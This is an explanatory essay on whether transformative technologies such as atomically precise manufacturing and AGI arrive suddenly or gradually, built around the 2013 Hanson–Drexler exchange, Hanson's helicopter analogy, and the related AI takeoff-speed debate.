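# Sudden or gradual arrival of transformative technology, and the helicopter-versus-hiking analogy

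## What "sudden" and "gradual" mean

A transformative technology is one that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some forecasters expect such a technology to arrive suddenly, in a jump that gives the world a mature form of something it barely had before. Others expect it to arrive gradually, through many steps that are each useful and a little better than the last. In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson criticised the engineer Eric Drexler's expectations for nanotechnology, and compared sudden arrival to a helicopter lifting hikers to a distant valley. People who forecast artificial intelligence have the same disagreement, which they usually call the debate over "takeoff speed".

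If a technology arrives gradually, people can test the weaker versions, find out what goes wrong, and change laws and habits as they go. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the AI case, describes a gradual path that leaves time to try out systems slightly below human level and to get governments involved. The drawback is that the outcome then depends on competing firms and states, and nobody is in a position to steer it. A sudden arrival would give little warning and might leave one party far ahead. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, argues in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that a jump makes two things more likely: a single high-stakes moment of deployment, and a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for its holder to prevail against everyone else. Arguably neither can happen without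 a large jump, so the case for planning around them depends on how likely a jump is.

### The two technologies

Atomically precise manufacturing is Drexler's term for factories that would build products by placing molecules exactly. The 2013 exchange used the older name, nanotechnology. Ordinary manufacturing cuts, melts, moulds and etches matter in bulk, and even its finest processes don't control the position of most individual atoms. Drexler proposes machines with molecule-sized working parts that would bring reactive molecules together so that each chemical bond forms where the design specifies. Larger machines would then assemble the pieces into goods of everyday size. He expects these factories to transform the economy because, if they worked as he hopes, they could make very strong materials, computers and more factories at low cost. Nobody has built such a factory. The word "nanotechnology"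 now also covers a good deal of chemistry and materials science, such as fine powders and coatings, and progress there is weak evidence about how near the factories are.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Its expected effects are very large because that work includes science, engineering and management, and a finished program can run in many copies at once. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from moderately useful to far beyond human ability, and the speed of takeoff is how long that takes. These terms are imprecise. AI systems are far better than people at some tasks while still worse at others, so two observers can disagree about whether a given system is general. *AGI is not a milestone* goes further, arguing that no threshold of capability has special significance and that AGI would have no immediate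 effect on the world. Someone who accepts this will see little point in asking which day AGI arrives, but can still ask how fast AI's abilities improve and whether they improve in jumps.

### Date, duration and the levels in between

In ordinary speech, "sudden" can mean that a technology arrives soon, that the transition takes little calendar time, or that the technology skips intermediate levels. Forecasts need to separate these three properties, which can vary independently, as the invented cases in this table show.

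| Case | Mature technology exists in | Transition takes | Intermediate levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon but smooth | 2035 | 8 years | All, each in use for some time |
| Soon and abrupt | 2030 | A few days | None |
| Late but abrupt | 2090 | A few days | None |
| Late, quick and smooth | 2080 | 1 year | All, each for a few weeks |
| Late, long and jumpy | 2080 | 30 years | Few: three leaps, 15 years apart |

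A commenter on the post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* describes how the fourth row could happen. Suppose that making AI systems larger is enough to reach superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond any human's, and that the first transformative system needs 3 × 10³³ computing operations while superintelligence needs 10³⁴. Both numbers are enormous, so the wait is long. But the larger is only about three times the smaller, so the two systems might arrive a year apart, and developers could build systems of every size in between.

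Progress of this sort is fast in calendar time but continuous, passing through every intermediate level. The writer Scott Alexander compares it to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous because any point is at nearly the same height as the points a millimetre away, but would still be a bad place to ski. Continuity alone does not ensure that people have time to respond or that rivals stay level. A six-month lead over the next firm is a sixtieth of a thirty-year transition but half of a one-year transition, even without a jump. Governments would also be short of time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers AI that drives a century of technological progress in a few years, during which decisions that are hard to reverse would come up in rapid succession.

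### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts judges whether an advance was a jump by comparing it with the past trend. It defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from the earlier trend. It measures the discontinuity's size as the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that would have produced the same improvement. If a measure has been rising by *r* points a year and one advance puts it *d* points above the trend line, the discontinuity is *d*/*r* years. With *r* = 40 and *d* = 200, it is five years. AI Impacts admits that how to extend the old trend is a matter of judgment.

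Its example is computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another, and AI Impacts found a 2007 jump in the best program's rating worth a little over five years of progress. AI Impacts' separate case study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, uses a straight-line trend in Elo points (the standard scale of chess strength) from 1984 to 2018, and puts the jump at four years and dates it to 2008. Part of the jump came from a change in the testing hardware. The association had moved some programs to a computer with twice the clock speed and eight times the memory, just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook the old leader. Other rating lists also recorded large jumps without changing hardware, so better software clearly caused some of the increase. But the average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points at the same time, roughly the amount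 by which the Swedish jump exceeded the jumps on other lists.

In the most famous event in computer chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, during a period when the Swedish ratings were climbing regularly. Steady progress can make headlines when it passes the human level, even without a discontinuity.

AI Impacts sets aside jumps that come only from counting the first instance of something new. When the first scooter of a new brand leaves the factory, the number of such scooters goes from zero to one, which on this measure is infinitely many years of progress in a day. Every new thing produces such a jump, so we learn very little from it. A new thing is more interesting if it also raises some broader measure that people had already been improving, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

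Another difficulty is that almost anything looks continuous at a fine enough scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects an abrupt takeoff, gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, whose pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He concludes that one can always find some continuous step, and that events can still affect people discontinuously. This seems right, so anyone forecasting gradual arrival has to claim not only that intermediate levels will exist, but that they will last long enough, and do enough, for somebody to use them.

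### Christiano's doubling test

Yudkowsky's partner in that exchange, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had proposed a precise definition of "slow takeoff" in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

Even a "slow" takeoff, as Christiano defines it, would be much faster than present growth. He put that growth at about 3% a year, at which rate output takes some 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. If the world economy doubled between 2031 and 2035 and doubled again in the following year, it would have quadrupled in five years, and Christiano's definition would still count this as slow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*,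 uses "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days, so by his definition the same five years would be moderate.

Daniel Kokotajlo applied the test to history, checking whether output had ever doubled over some period without first doubling over a period at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. Estimates for such early periods are sparse, but if they are taken at face value, even the industrial revolution counts as a slow takeoff, so the test for gradualness is easy to meet by the standards of recorded history.

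Christiano wanted to capture the state of the world before very powerful AI exists. He thinks weaker systems will already have changed a great deal by then, whereas on the fast view, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% with no period at 30% in between. Yudkowsky rejects that description of his view. He expects growth to stay near its trend until the world ends abruptly. He is willing to predict that no four-year doubling will come first, so the test does distinguish his view from Christiano's, but he thinks output is a poor measure of what AI can do. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour rather than a day adds almost nothing to output if approval takes up the rest of the year, and neither do self-driving cars that aren't allowed on the roads. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* therefore split takeoff speed in two: how quickly AI's capabilities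 improve around the human level, and how quickly its impact on the world grows.

The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that smooth progress in AI can fail the test even without regulation. A commenter there works out roughly where the boundary lies. Assume that AI simply substitutes for people, that people's output stays at 1, and that AI's output multiplies by *g* every year. When AI's output is *x*, total output is 1 + *x*, and a year later it is 1 + *gx*. Total output therefore doubles within a year once *x* reaches 1/(*g* − 2). If AI output triples each year, *x* is 1 at that point. The economy has almost doubled over the previous four years, and a little growth in human output completes the doubling, so takeoff is just barely slow. If AI output grows tenfold each year, *x* is only an eighth. The economy has then grown by only an eighth, plus whatever people added,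 when the one-year doubling begins, so takeoff counts as fast even though AI's output grew smoothly. The commenter expects reality to be slower than this model, because people and AI working together produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone.

The word "slow" also suggests a late date, which may be backwards. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term* tentatively predicts that a smooth takeoff would finish at an earlier date, since useful AI would speed up AI research along the way, whereas before a sharp takeoff AI would contribute little until near the end. Christiano likewise held that slow takeoff means larger effects sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this treats the date at which superintelligence comes within reach as fixed, when people who expect gradual improvement usually put that date later. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* claims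 that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon than if it comes late. So all the rows of the table are possible, but hardly anyone thinks they are equally likely. Several commenters on the terminology post would drop the adjectives, name a starting point and an end point, and say how many months or years they expect in between.

### Jumps to AGI and growth from AGI

Even when people choose their words carefully, it can be unclear whether they mean a sudden jump to AGI or sudden change after it. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, by the researcher Ben Garfinkel (2020), separates two hypotheses that earlier discussions often conflated. Sudden emergence means that AI systems remain mostly inconsequential until an extremely capable one appears. Explosive aftermath means very rapid growth once AGI exists. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes the first as "a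 discontinuity to (rather than from) AGI" and notes that when people say "hard takeoff", it is often unclear which they mean.

Either can happen without the other. A laboratory might suddenly build a human-level system that then improves no faster than ordinary research allows. Or AI might improve gradually for decades, with systems widely used at every stage, until they are good enough at AI research to set off a runaway acceleration. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect explosive progress eventually, and their disagreement is almost entirely about emergence. The two hypotheses also need different evidence. A long record of technologies improving in small steps counts against sudden emergence, but it is much weaker evidence about an aftermath in which the technology itself does the research.

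## The Hanson–Drexler exchange and the helicopter analogy

Drexler's *Radical Abundance*, published in May 2013, describes atomically precise manufacturing and how it would affect economies, the environment and relations between states. His *Engines of Creation* had brought nanotechnology to public attention 27 years earlier. Hanson criticised the new book on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, and the argument continued in two more posts. He had also argued about sudden change in late 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly.

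### The critique and the analogy

Hanson begins *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013) by calling Drexler one of his heroes. He accepts that physical law allows the factories Drexler describes, and thinks Drexler is probably right about their economics. The factories would be hardly bigger than their products, switch quickly from one product to another, and need fewer rare elements. Each extra item would cost little more than its energy, cooling and raw materials.

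Drexler works out from known physics what future machines could do, a method he calls exploratory engineering. Hanson points out that this method reveals little about how fast such machines will be developed. Two very different futures would fit everything Drexler has shown. In one, technology keeps improving at today's rate for a few more centuries, until it reaches the limits of what nanotechnology allows on Earth. In the other, improvement slows to a tenth of today's rate and continues for millennia, while income per person falls to subsistence and stays there. Yet Hanson thinks that when Drexler discusses social consequences, he seems to assume full nanotechnology will appear rather suddenly. Hanson quotes him on a change as deep as the Industrial Revolution but at internet speed, and on an "accelerating upward spiral of capabilities".

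Hanson compares this to a helicopter that picks up hikers and carries them to a distant valley. He doesn't say what each part stands for, but a few paragraphs earlier he describes a wide landscape of intermediate capabilities that people have so far only partly crossed. The hikers, then, are humanity, or at least everyone who develops and uses technology. Walking is ordinary research and investment, and the distant valley is full nanotechnology. Hikers who arrived by helicopter would have the mature factories without having used the mediocre ones.

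Hanson can't find a helicopter in the book. Drexler's only argument for suddenness, as he reads it, is that people who have full nanotechnology can do many things quickly. But that describes life in the valley, and a helicopter has to come to where the hikers are now. It would have to speed up development while nanotechnology is still poor, by enough to make the intermediate stages too short to matter. Hanson notes that jet aircraft can circle the world quickly today, but this hardly means that the first nation to have any industry could have taken over the world.

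Peter (2013), reviewing the book *Radical Abundance* in a Bayesian Investor Blog post of the same title, also finds no convincing case for Drexler's prediction that progress will accelerate someday.

### Drexler's protest

Three weeks after the critique, Hanson published Drexler's reply with a response of his own. Drexler disputed both the evidence and the conclusion. Hanson had guessed from progress since 1986 that full nanotechnology was still one to three centuries away. Drexler answered that "nanotechnology" had become a marketing label, that most of the work funded under it was materials science, and that American programmes had deliberately turned away from atomically precise manufacturing. He compared extrapolating from that work to projecting the abilities of passenger aircraft from progress in catapults. He said the relevant progress had come in the molecular sciences, where atomically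 precise three-dimensional fabrication had grown in scale from hundreds of atoms to many millions. He thought the barriers to using these abilities faster were largely conceptual and institutional.

Drexler may well be right about which trend to follow, but his own figures are consistent with gradual growth. If "hundreds" means 500 and "many millions" means 5 million, the structures grew ten-thousandfold in 27 years, doubling about every two years. Atom counts can also overstate complexity, since a large structure may repeat one simple pattern. Peter believes that the million-atom DNA structures in the book are as complex as Drexler implies, but adds that a reader relying only on the book might suspect otherwise.

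Drexler protested that he had described a potential pace of change without predicting it. He wrote that progress could accelerate sharply if particular technical preconditions were met, and that he had explained why in the main text and an appendix. He couldn't recall stating any expectation about timing.

This mostly works as a defence against the charge of predicting an early date. Hanson accepted that Drexler had only sometimes suggested that nanotechnology might come soon and hadn't pressed the point. Outside the book, Drexler has sometimes been less cautious. According to the description of *Radical Abundance* on the Oxford Martin School's website, people will "soon" have this power. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* reports that in 1995 Drexler predicted complete assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, by 2026. He was careful again in 2014, when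 he told the charity evaluator GiveWell that, with enough money and wide agreement on how to proceed, it would be hard to rule out atomically precise manufacturing within ten years of starting a serious programme.

The protest is weaker against the charge of suddenness. Hanson replied that the book goes well beyond pointing out a possibility, because Drexler relies on the sudden scenario throughout his analysis of social consequences. Hanson has the stronger argument here, since a writer who claims only that sudden change is possible has no reason to analyse that case and leave out the slow one.

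The conditional claim also leaves open how demanding its conditions are. If developers must already have most of the abilities of a mature factory before progress can accelerate, then the fast part is a short last stretch, and the world has gone nearly all the way on foot. If the conditions are modest, there may be something like a helicopter partway along the trail. In his letter, Drexler calls the threshold "relatively accessible", so he evidently has the second case in mind. That is a substantial technical claim, and two sympathetic readers finished his book without feeling he had established it.

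### Designs that spread like files

The main argument for suddenness that Hanson could find in the book was that a revolution in physical goods could "unfold at the speed of new digital media". In a world of general-purpose factories, a product is a file of instructions. The reviewer at Fourmilab compares this with books, music and films, which have become files that people copy at no cost, send around the world in seconds and open on any suitable device. Someone who designed a better bicycle in the morning could have customers on every continent making it by evening.

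Hanson answered that fast copying doesn't produce fast improvement. Novelists, musicians and programmers already distribute their work as files, yet novels and music aren't getting rapidly better. Software has improved, but he thought better hardware was the likely cause. Digital distribution gets a finished design into use sooner, but it does much less to help people think of the next one faster.

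Some of Hanson's readers thought this unfair to software. One cited a 43,000-fold efficiency gain from better algorithms, reported on a page Hanson himself had linked to. Another listed open-source projects and package managers, tools that fetch and install other people's code, as ways file sharing has sped up programming. The reply in the comments was that software had also improved dramatically before distribution became trivial, and that the gains since then hadn't been much faster. This is the right comparison, because Drexler's case depends on progress speeding up after the change, not just continuing. Novels are a poor test either way, because nobody can measure whether a novel is ten times better in the way they can measure whether a motor is ten times lighter.

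In the second round, Drexler quoted passages from his book that covered more than distribution. A firm with a new design today has to build prototypes, work out how to mass-produce it, and build a plant. Atomically precise factories would remove most of those delays and make production fast and easy to expand. Hanson replied that writers, musicians and programmers have escaped those delays too, yet their products aren't improving much faster than before. So there would have to be reasons beyond the removal of those delays to expect a rapid advance.

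Hanson had been a little more generous in an earlier paper, *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, where he expected general-purpose plants to lower the cost of designing and retooling for new products, and so to bring more varied products and "more rapid product evolution". Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, a chapter of an earlier book on nanotechnology, makes the same point by comparing how long tests take. Engineers in spaceflight may wait years or decades to try a new idea, while programmers can try one in minutes or hours. A team that can run a trial every day gets about 3,650 in a decade, compared with five for a team that needs two years per trial.

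The chapter also predicts that experiments with the first working molecular manipulators will be quick, since single chemical steps can take seconds. In the analogy, quick trials would help people who are still a long way from the valley. But faster trials won't speed researchers up much if they spend most of their time working out what to try or what went wrong. A commenter on Hanson's critique said that the instruments for inspecting atomically precise work seemed to be improving slowly, though he doubted that this would cause a delay of more than a decade.

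### Better materials and better tools

In his second-round passages, Drexler also argues that manufacturers wouldn't have to redesign a car to gain from the new technology. They could replace its structural parts with lighter, stronger and cheaper ones. If a firm could offer vehicles with half the mass, or electronic systems with ten thousand times the capacity, at lower prices than current ones, buyers would switch quickly and the supply chains behind the old products would collapse.

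Hanson agreed that this would happen if a broad, mature ability appeared suddenly, but objected that they were supposed to be discussing how fast the ability itself would appear. He pictured molecular production lines gradually becoming cheaper, faster and more reliable, accepting more kinds of molecular building block, forming more kinds of bond, and needing less human help. If the new parts cut the mass of a vehicle by 7% a year, halving the mass of cars would take about ten years, and each model would be slightly better than the last.

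Gradual improvement can have a fairly sudden effect, though neither man emphasised this. Buyers compare prices, and a product that is slightly too expensive may sell very little. A new material that starts at a hundred times the price of steel and gets 20% cheaper every year will take about twenty years to match it. For most of that time only a few specialised buyers will be interested, and then a large market may switch within a few years. A commenter on the critique made the same point about solar panels, which can become very profitable almost overnight once their electricity is as cheap as the grid's. The change in sales is sudden, but anyone who had followed the price would have expected it.

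Drexler's "upward spiral" is the claim that capabilities build on one another, with each generation of tools making the next. His preferred route, as he described it to GiveWell, starts with soft, biological materials. The first device would be something like a 3D printer working in solution. Its head would move in steps of about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) and expose chosen sites on a surface, where molecules drifting in the liquid would attach. Later machines would use stiffer materials and more mechanical transport, and gradually do without the liquid.

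Tools have always helped people make better tools, and much of this has produced steady growth. For a spiral to accelerate, each generation must also take less time to arrive than the last. Suppose the first takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Then all the later generations together take less than another ten years. If each takes nine-tenths as long instead, they could take up to another ninety. Whether the spiral produces a revolution within a working lifetime or over a century therefore depends largely on this ratio, for which Drexler gave no figure in the exchange. A single difficult step could also interrupt the series. The physicist Richard Jones, who shares Drexler's preference for starting with soft materials, told GiveWell that he couldn't see how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, although he couldn't rule it out on technical grounds.

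Peter suggests a reason for acceleration that he doesn't remember finding in the book. Once venture capitalists realise that a few years of effort will lead to commercial products, they will put far more money into the field. Unlike the capabilities of a finished nanofactory, this money could speed up development before anyone has built one. But the investors would arrive only when products are a few years away, and by then the hikers have walked most of the route. A commenter on *My Critique Of Drexler* proposed another cause. He accepted Hanson's long timetable for human researchers, but thought it perfectly reasonable to expect an acceleration if sophisticated machine intelligence did much of the work. Such AI would count as a helicopter, since it could exist without nanotechnology. How suddenly nanotechnology arrived would then depend on when the AI arrived and how good it was at this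 kind of research.

### Factories that make factories

The most dramatic numbers come from machines that copy themselves. In a passage of *Engines of Creation* that Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reproduce, Drexler imagined a replicator of about a billion atoms. If it places a million atoms a second, it needs 1,000 seconds, a little under 17 minutes, to build a copy. The copy then builds copies too, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, or 36 doublings, and

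2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736,

which is about 69 billion machines. Drexler adds that in less than a day they would weigh a ton.

If the atoms are mostly carbon, one replicator weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, and the 69 billion that exist after ten hours weigh just over a milligram in total. Their total weight reaches a ton about eight hours later, after some 65 doublings in all. By this arithmetic the growth is abrupt, at least while raw materials, energy and cooling last.

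But the calculation starts from a working replicator, so it leaves out the time people spend learning to build the first one. If engineers doubled the replicator's speed, so that it copied itself in 500 seconds, the first ton would come about nine hours sooner, but the first replicator wouldn't come any sooner. The same distinction applies to a forecast by Jim Von Ehr, who founded the nanotechnology company Zyvex. In Foresight Institute's *Zyvex founder Jim Von Ehr*, he expects simple, blocklike objects within five years and fairly rapid growth in capabilities from that point. He could be right about the growth even if the first objects took fifty years.

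Drexler later moved away from free-floating replicators towards factories with fixed machinery, but he told GiveWell in 2015 that a metre-sized nanofactory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling. This is his best reason for expecting rapid change of some kind, and the 2013 exchange barely touched on it. Hanson had taken the idea seriously in his earlier paper. The most radical of its five scenarios has a manufacturing plant that can copy itself in much less than a year, and he accepted that whoever achieved this first could gain a "large and sudden" cost advantage.

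He added that the size of the advantage would depend on what factories cost just beforehand. If older factories were already cheap, and perhaps idle most of the time as home computers are, a factory that copied itself would save its owner little. The advantage also depends on how good the first self-copying factory is. One that took eight months to copy itself, needed a staff of technicians and broke down often would be only slightly better than an ordinary plant, and its successors could improve over years. The figure of 69 billion machines comes from assuming that the first replicator works as well as a mature one.

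### What free manufacturing would be worth

If the factories did arrive at once, the growth in output would depend on manufacturing's share of the economy, which Hanson put at about 15% of spending in a 2010 interview. In an economy of 100 workers, that would mean 15 make goods and 85 do everything else. If factories made all the goods for free, the 15 could join the other 85. Assuming they were equally productive there, the economy would supply 100/85 as much of everything else as before, an increase of just under 18%, and the free factories could raise the supply of goods to match. In general, making a share *s* of the economy free multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*), so output would double only if manufacturing made up half of spending.

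At the 3% a year that Christiano took as present growth, an 18% gain is worth about five and a half years of progress. If it came overnight, it would be a five-and-a-half-year discontinuity in world output by AI Impacts' measure. That would be remarkable, but far short of another Industrial Revolution. The true gain from making today's products more cheaply would probably be even smaller, because nanofactories wouldn't be quite free. According to Hanson's paper on the five scenarios, their owners would still pay for energy, raw materials, waste disposal, marketing, regulation and design.

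The limit holds only as long as the factories make the same kinds of goods as before. Hanson himself wrote in his 2013 critique that a sudden appearance of advanced nanotechnology would imply a "vast increase" in income per person. That is consistent with the limit if most of the value of nanotechnology lies in things that people can't make today. Drexler's 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, includes computers that perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second on one watt, along with materials far stronger than those now in use. Machines built from such parts might do much of the work of the other 85 people, or make it far more productive, and then the 15% figure would no longer be a useful guide. But somebody would first have to invent those machines, and other people would have to find uses for them, which would take time even if manufacturing were instant.

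### The fear of a sudden military lead

Of everything in the book, Drexler's worry about war depends most on suddenness. He notes that rival states have usually developed new military technologies years apart, as with nuclear weapons, satellites, computer chips and stealth aircraft. With atomically precise manufacturing, the later stages of development and the expansion of production could happen so fast that an ordinary gap between rivals would become an enormous difference in strength. He thinks a lead of months, or even less, might be enough. He also worries about terrorists gaining unrestricted access to this kind of manufacturing, and concludes that states have a vital interest in preventing this and might cooperate to do so.

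If two states start with the same production capacity and each doubles it every *D* months, but one starts *L* months earlier, the leader will have 2 to the power *L*/*D* times the capacity of its rival.

| Production doubles every | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 20 years | Under 1% |
| 1 year | 19% |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | About 8,000 times |

The first row resembles ordinary industry, and shows why the first country with factories couldn't use them to conquer everyone else. The last rows show what Drexler fears. If the factories doubled every 1,000 seconds, the formula would give absurd numbers, but in practice the leader would run out of raw materials, energy or space. Production also isn't the same as military strength, since a state with a thousand new factories and no new weapons to make in them has gained less than it appears. Hanson observed in the earlier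 paper that how suddenly an advantage appeared would depend on how long the lead was, how long a factory took to copy itself, and whether anyone had designs that made use of the lower costs.

Drexler hoped that abundance would instead give states less reason to fight over raw materials and export markets, since everyone could make what they needed from common elements. Hanson took him to mean that people would feel they had enough, and objected that even very rich people work hard to get more. Drexler replied that he had been writing about the vital interests of nations, which are quite different from the desires of individuals. Hanson accepted that this was the context, but found it hard to imagine nations not caring about resources when their citizens still do.

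Expecting a jump can be dangerous even if the jump never happens. Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, made this argument to GiveWell, which reports it in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015). A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead might join an arms race or attack first. Anyone who warns governments of a jump should therefore have good grounds, as should anyone who reassures them.

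The people GiveWell interviewed thought it extremely unlikely that a close observer of the field would be surprised by the technology's arrival, unless a government ran a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They disagreed about how plausible such a project was. Phoenix thought it might take as little as ten years and give no warning, since a government could hire competent but little-known scientists and prepare its designs before the tools were ready. Adam Marblestone, who worked on molecular technologies at MIT, expected others to notice the gaps in chemical shipments, funding and researchers' time. He also thought secrecy would slow the work, because early progress in a field depends on lucky discoveries that a central plan would not allow for. He gave the example of DNA origami, a technique for making DNA fold into chosen shapes.

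### Between walking and flying

Hanson's analogy exposes the mistake of concluding that nanotechnology will come quickly because people could do many things quickly once it is mature. Good roads inside a valley don't make the valley easy for hikers to reach. Several of Drexler's reasons concern advantages that would only help after nanotechnology had arrived. Product files are of little use without a factory to read them, and copying factories requires a first factory.

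The analogy misleads by offering only two ways to travel, when hikers may also come to a road or find a vehicle. Suppose that the valley is 300 km away and the hikers cover 20 km a day. After three days they have walked 60 km, and a careful observer predicts that they need another twelve days. Then they reach a road, find a car and drive the remaining 240 km in three hours at 80 km/h. They have passed through every place on the way, but the observer's forecast was still badly wrong, and the people in the valley had only an afternoon to prepare. Steady progress in the past, even if Hanson has measured it correctly, can't rule out a sudden acceleration like this.

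Drexler's position is more like walking to a road and then driving than like taking a helicopter, because he expects progress to accelerate sharply after a threshold. He told GiveWell in 2014 that development could be surprisingly fast, but that people who knew what to look for would see substantial advances, such as stiffer structures and machines with more moving parts, before the mature technology arrived. This progress is fast but continuous, so Hanson's objection that Drexler skips the intermediate stages doesn't apply. Hanson's demand for an argument still does, because Drexler has to give some reason to think that the road exists and begins well short of the valley.

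A helicopter also comes from outside and belongs to somebody else, while people who develop a technology build their own transport from what they find along the way. A crude molecular machine might help them build a better one, or it might be a dead end, and they may not know which until they try. Hanson's hikers also travel together, whereas in Drexler's military scenario one party finds the car first and drives off, which can happen even if everyone could see the road on the map.

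## Seeing a technology clearly and being close to it

Hanson complained that Drexler had given no argument for sudden nanotechnology, and added a saying about not confusing a clear vision with a short distance. The forecaster Paul Saffo has a better-known wording, "Never mistake a clear view for a short distance." It heads *Paul Saffo on rules for forecasting* (2005), a listener's notes on one of his talks.

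Saffo (2008), in *Embracing Uncertainty*, blames the mistake on straight-line thinking. New technologies tend to follow an S-curve, starting slowly, rising steeply and then levelling off, so people who expect a straight line overestimate what the early years will bring. According to the listener's notes, the error reverses after the turning point, when people are equally likely to underestimate the speed of change, but the maxim covers only the early error.

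People judge distance partly by haze, so mountains look closer in clean air. They may make a similar mistake with machines. Someone who has worked out a finished device in detail can picture it vividly but can't picture the failed prototypes and missing suppliers along the way, and can easily leave them out when judging how far off the device is.

Saffo made the same mistake himself in the 2008 talk, when he expected cheap sensors to produce a "robot takeoff" by the end of that decade. He had seen robot cars race across the Mojave Desert, where none finished in 2004 and five of 23 did in 2005. But ordinary passengers couldn't hail a car with nobody at the wheel in any American city until 2020.

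### What physics can settle

Drexler traces exploratory engineering back to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who worked out the theory of space rockets. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, he describes the method as a study of the "timeless implications of known physical law". Tsiolkovsky's result shows what this means. If a rocket starts with mass *m*₀, ends with mass *m*₁ after burning its fuel, and expels its exhaust at speed *v*, then it gains a speed of

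*v* × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁).

Reaching orbit requires no new physics. Staying in a low orbit takes a speed of about 8 km/s. With an exhaust speed of 4 km/s, the logarithm in the rocket equation must equal 2, so the rocket must weigh about 7.4 times as much at the start as at the end, and about 86% of its starting weight must be fuel. Air resistance and gravity increase the fuel needed, while dropping empty stages reduces it.

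Tsiolkovsky published this in 1903, and the first satellite flew in 1957. The formula would have been just as true if the wait had been ten years or three hundred. It leaves out the tools for making pumps and heat-resistant engines, and the work of getting thousands of parts to function together. It also can't be used to predict what a launch will cost or whether anyone will pay for one. The money came largely from armies that wanted missiles.

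Drexler agrees with Hanson on the limits of the method. A chapter on Foresight Institute's website, from a book Drexler co-wrote in the early 1990s, says that technology timetables "can't be calculated from the laws of nature" and that people can only guess at them.

Some scientists think the method has established less about nanotechnology than Hanson thinks. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that no machine could have fingers fine enough to place single atoms as Drexler wanted. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the performance of nanofactories can be calculated in theory but not reliably predicted. George Whitesides, a pioneer of self-assembling molecules, told MIT Technology Review that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as real expertise in the field grew. None of this proves that nanofactories are impossible. But one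 equation can show that a rocket can reach orbit, whereas a nanofactory depends on many separate mechanisms, and researchers have tested few of them.

### Designing before the tools exist

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that engineers could use known science to design molecular machines long before anyone could build them. He called this design-ahead. When the tools arrive, the designs already exist, so people can exploit the tools much faster than they otherwise would.

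Suppose the tools are 30 years away, design takes 10 years, and building takes 2. If the designers wait for the tools, the machine arrives in year 42. If they start early, it arrives in year 32, and the last stage shrinks from 12 years to 2. So early design is a reason to expect an abrupt finish. But it doesn't shorten the 30-year wait for the tools, and it can't bring the machine forward by more than the time design takes.

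Some of this work exists. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) describes a motor in Drexler's *Nanosystems* that would turn 48 billion times a minute, and free software from Nanorex for designing molecular machines. Drexler's supporters can also point out that atoms of one kind are identical and obey well-understood laws, which should make untested designs more reliable than in most branches of engineering.

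But designers can't test a machine they can't yet build, so small uncertainties compound. If a machine depends on 100 untested design decisions, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The designers also have to guess which tools will become available. Most of the machines in *Nanosystems* consist of stiff, diamond-like parts working in a vacuum, while the most promising tools today handle DNA and protein in water.

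### Babbage's engines

Charles Babbage's calculating machines are an unusually complete test of design-ahead. He began his first Difference Engine, a machine for computing mathematical tables, in the early 1820s, and the British government spent about £17,000 on it. His engineer assembled a working portion in 1832, but work stopped soon afterwards in a dispute over money. Babbage then turned to a far more ambitious machine, the Analytical Engine, which he described in 1837 and which would have followed programs on punched cards. The first working program-controlled computers appeared more than a century later, in the early 1940s.

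The chapter on Foresight Institute's site attributes Babbage's failure to his need for parts more precise than the workshops of his time could make. That is probably too simple. Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son, finished a smaller difference engine in 1853. Between 1985 and 1991, the Science Museum in London built the calculating section of Babbage's second Difference Engine from drawings he had made in the late 1840s. The builders kept to a precision they believed Victorian engineers could have achieved, and the machine worked. Babbage could probably have had any single part made, but he lacked a cheap way to make thousands of nearly identical ones. He also wore out his sponsors' patience by starting on better machines before finishing the first.

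Even with full drawings, the museum needed six years and had to correct several mistakes in the design. By then any pocket calculator could do the same job. The engineers of the 1940s had made little use of Babbage's detailed plans, so plans drawn a century earlier saved them almost no time.

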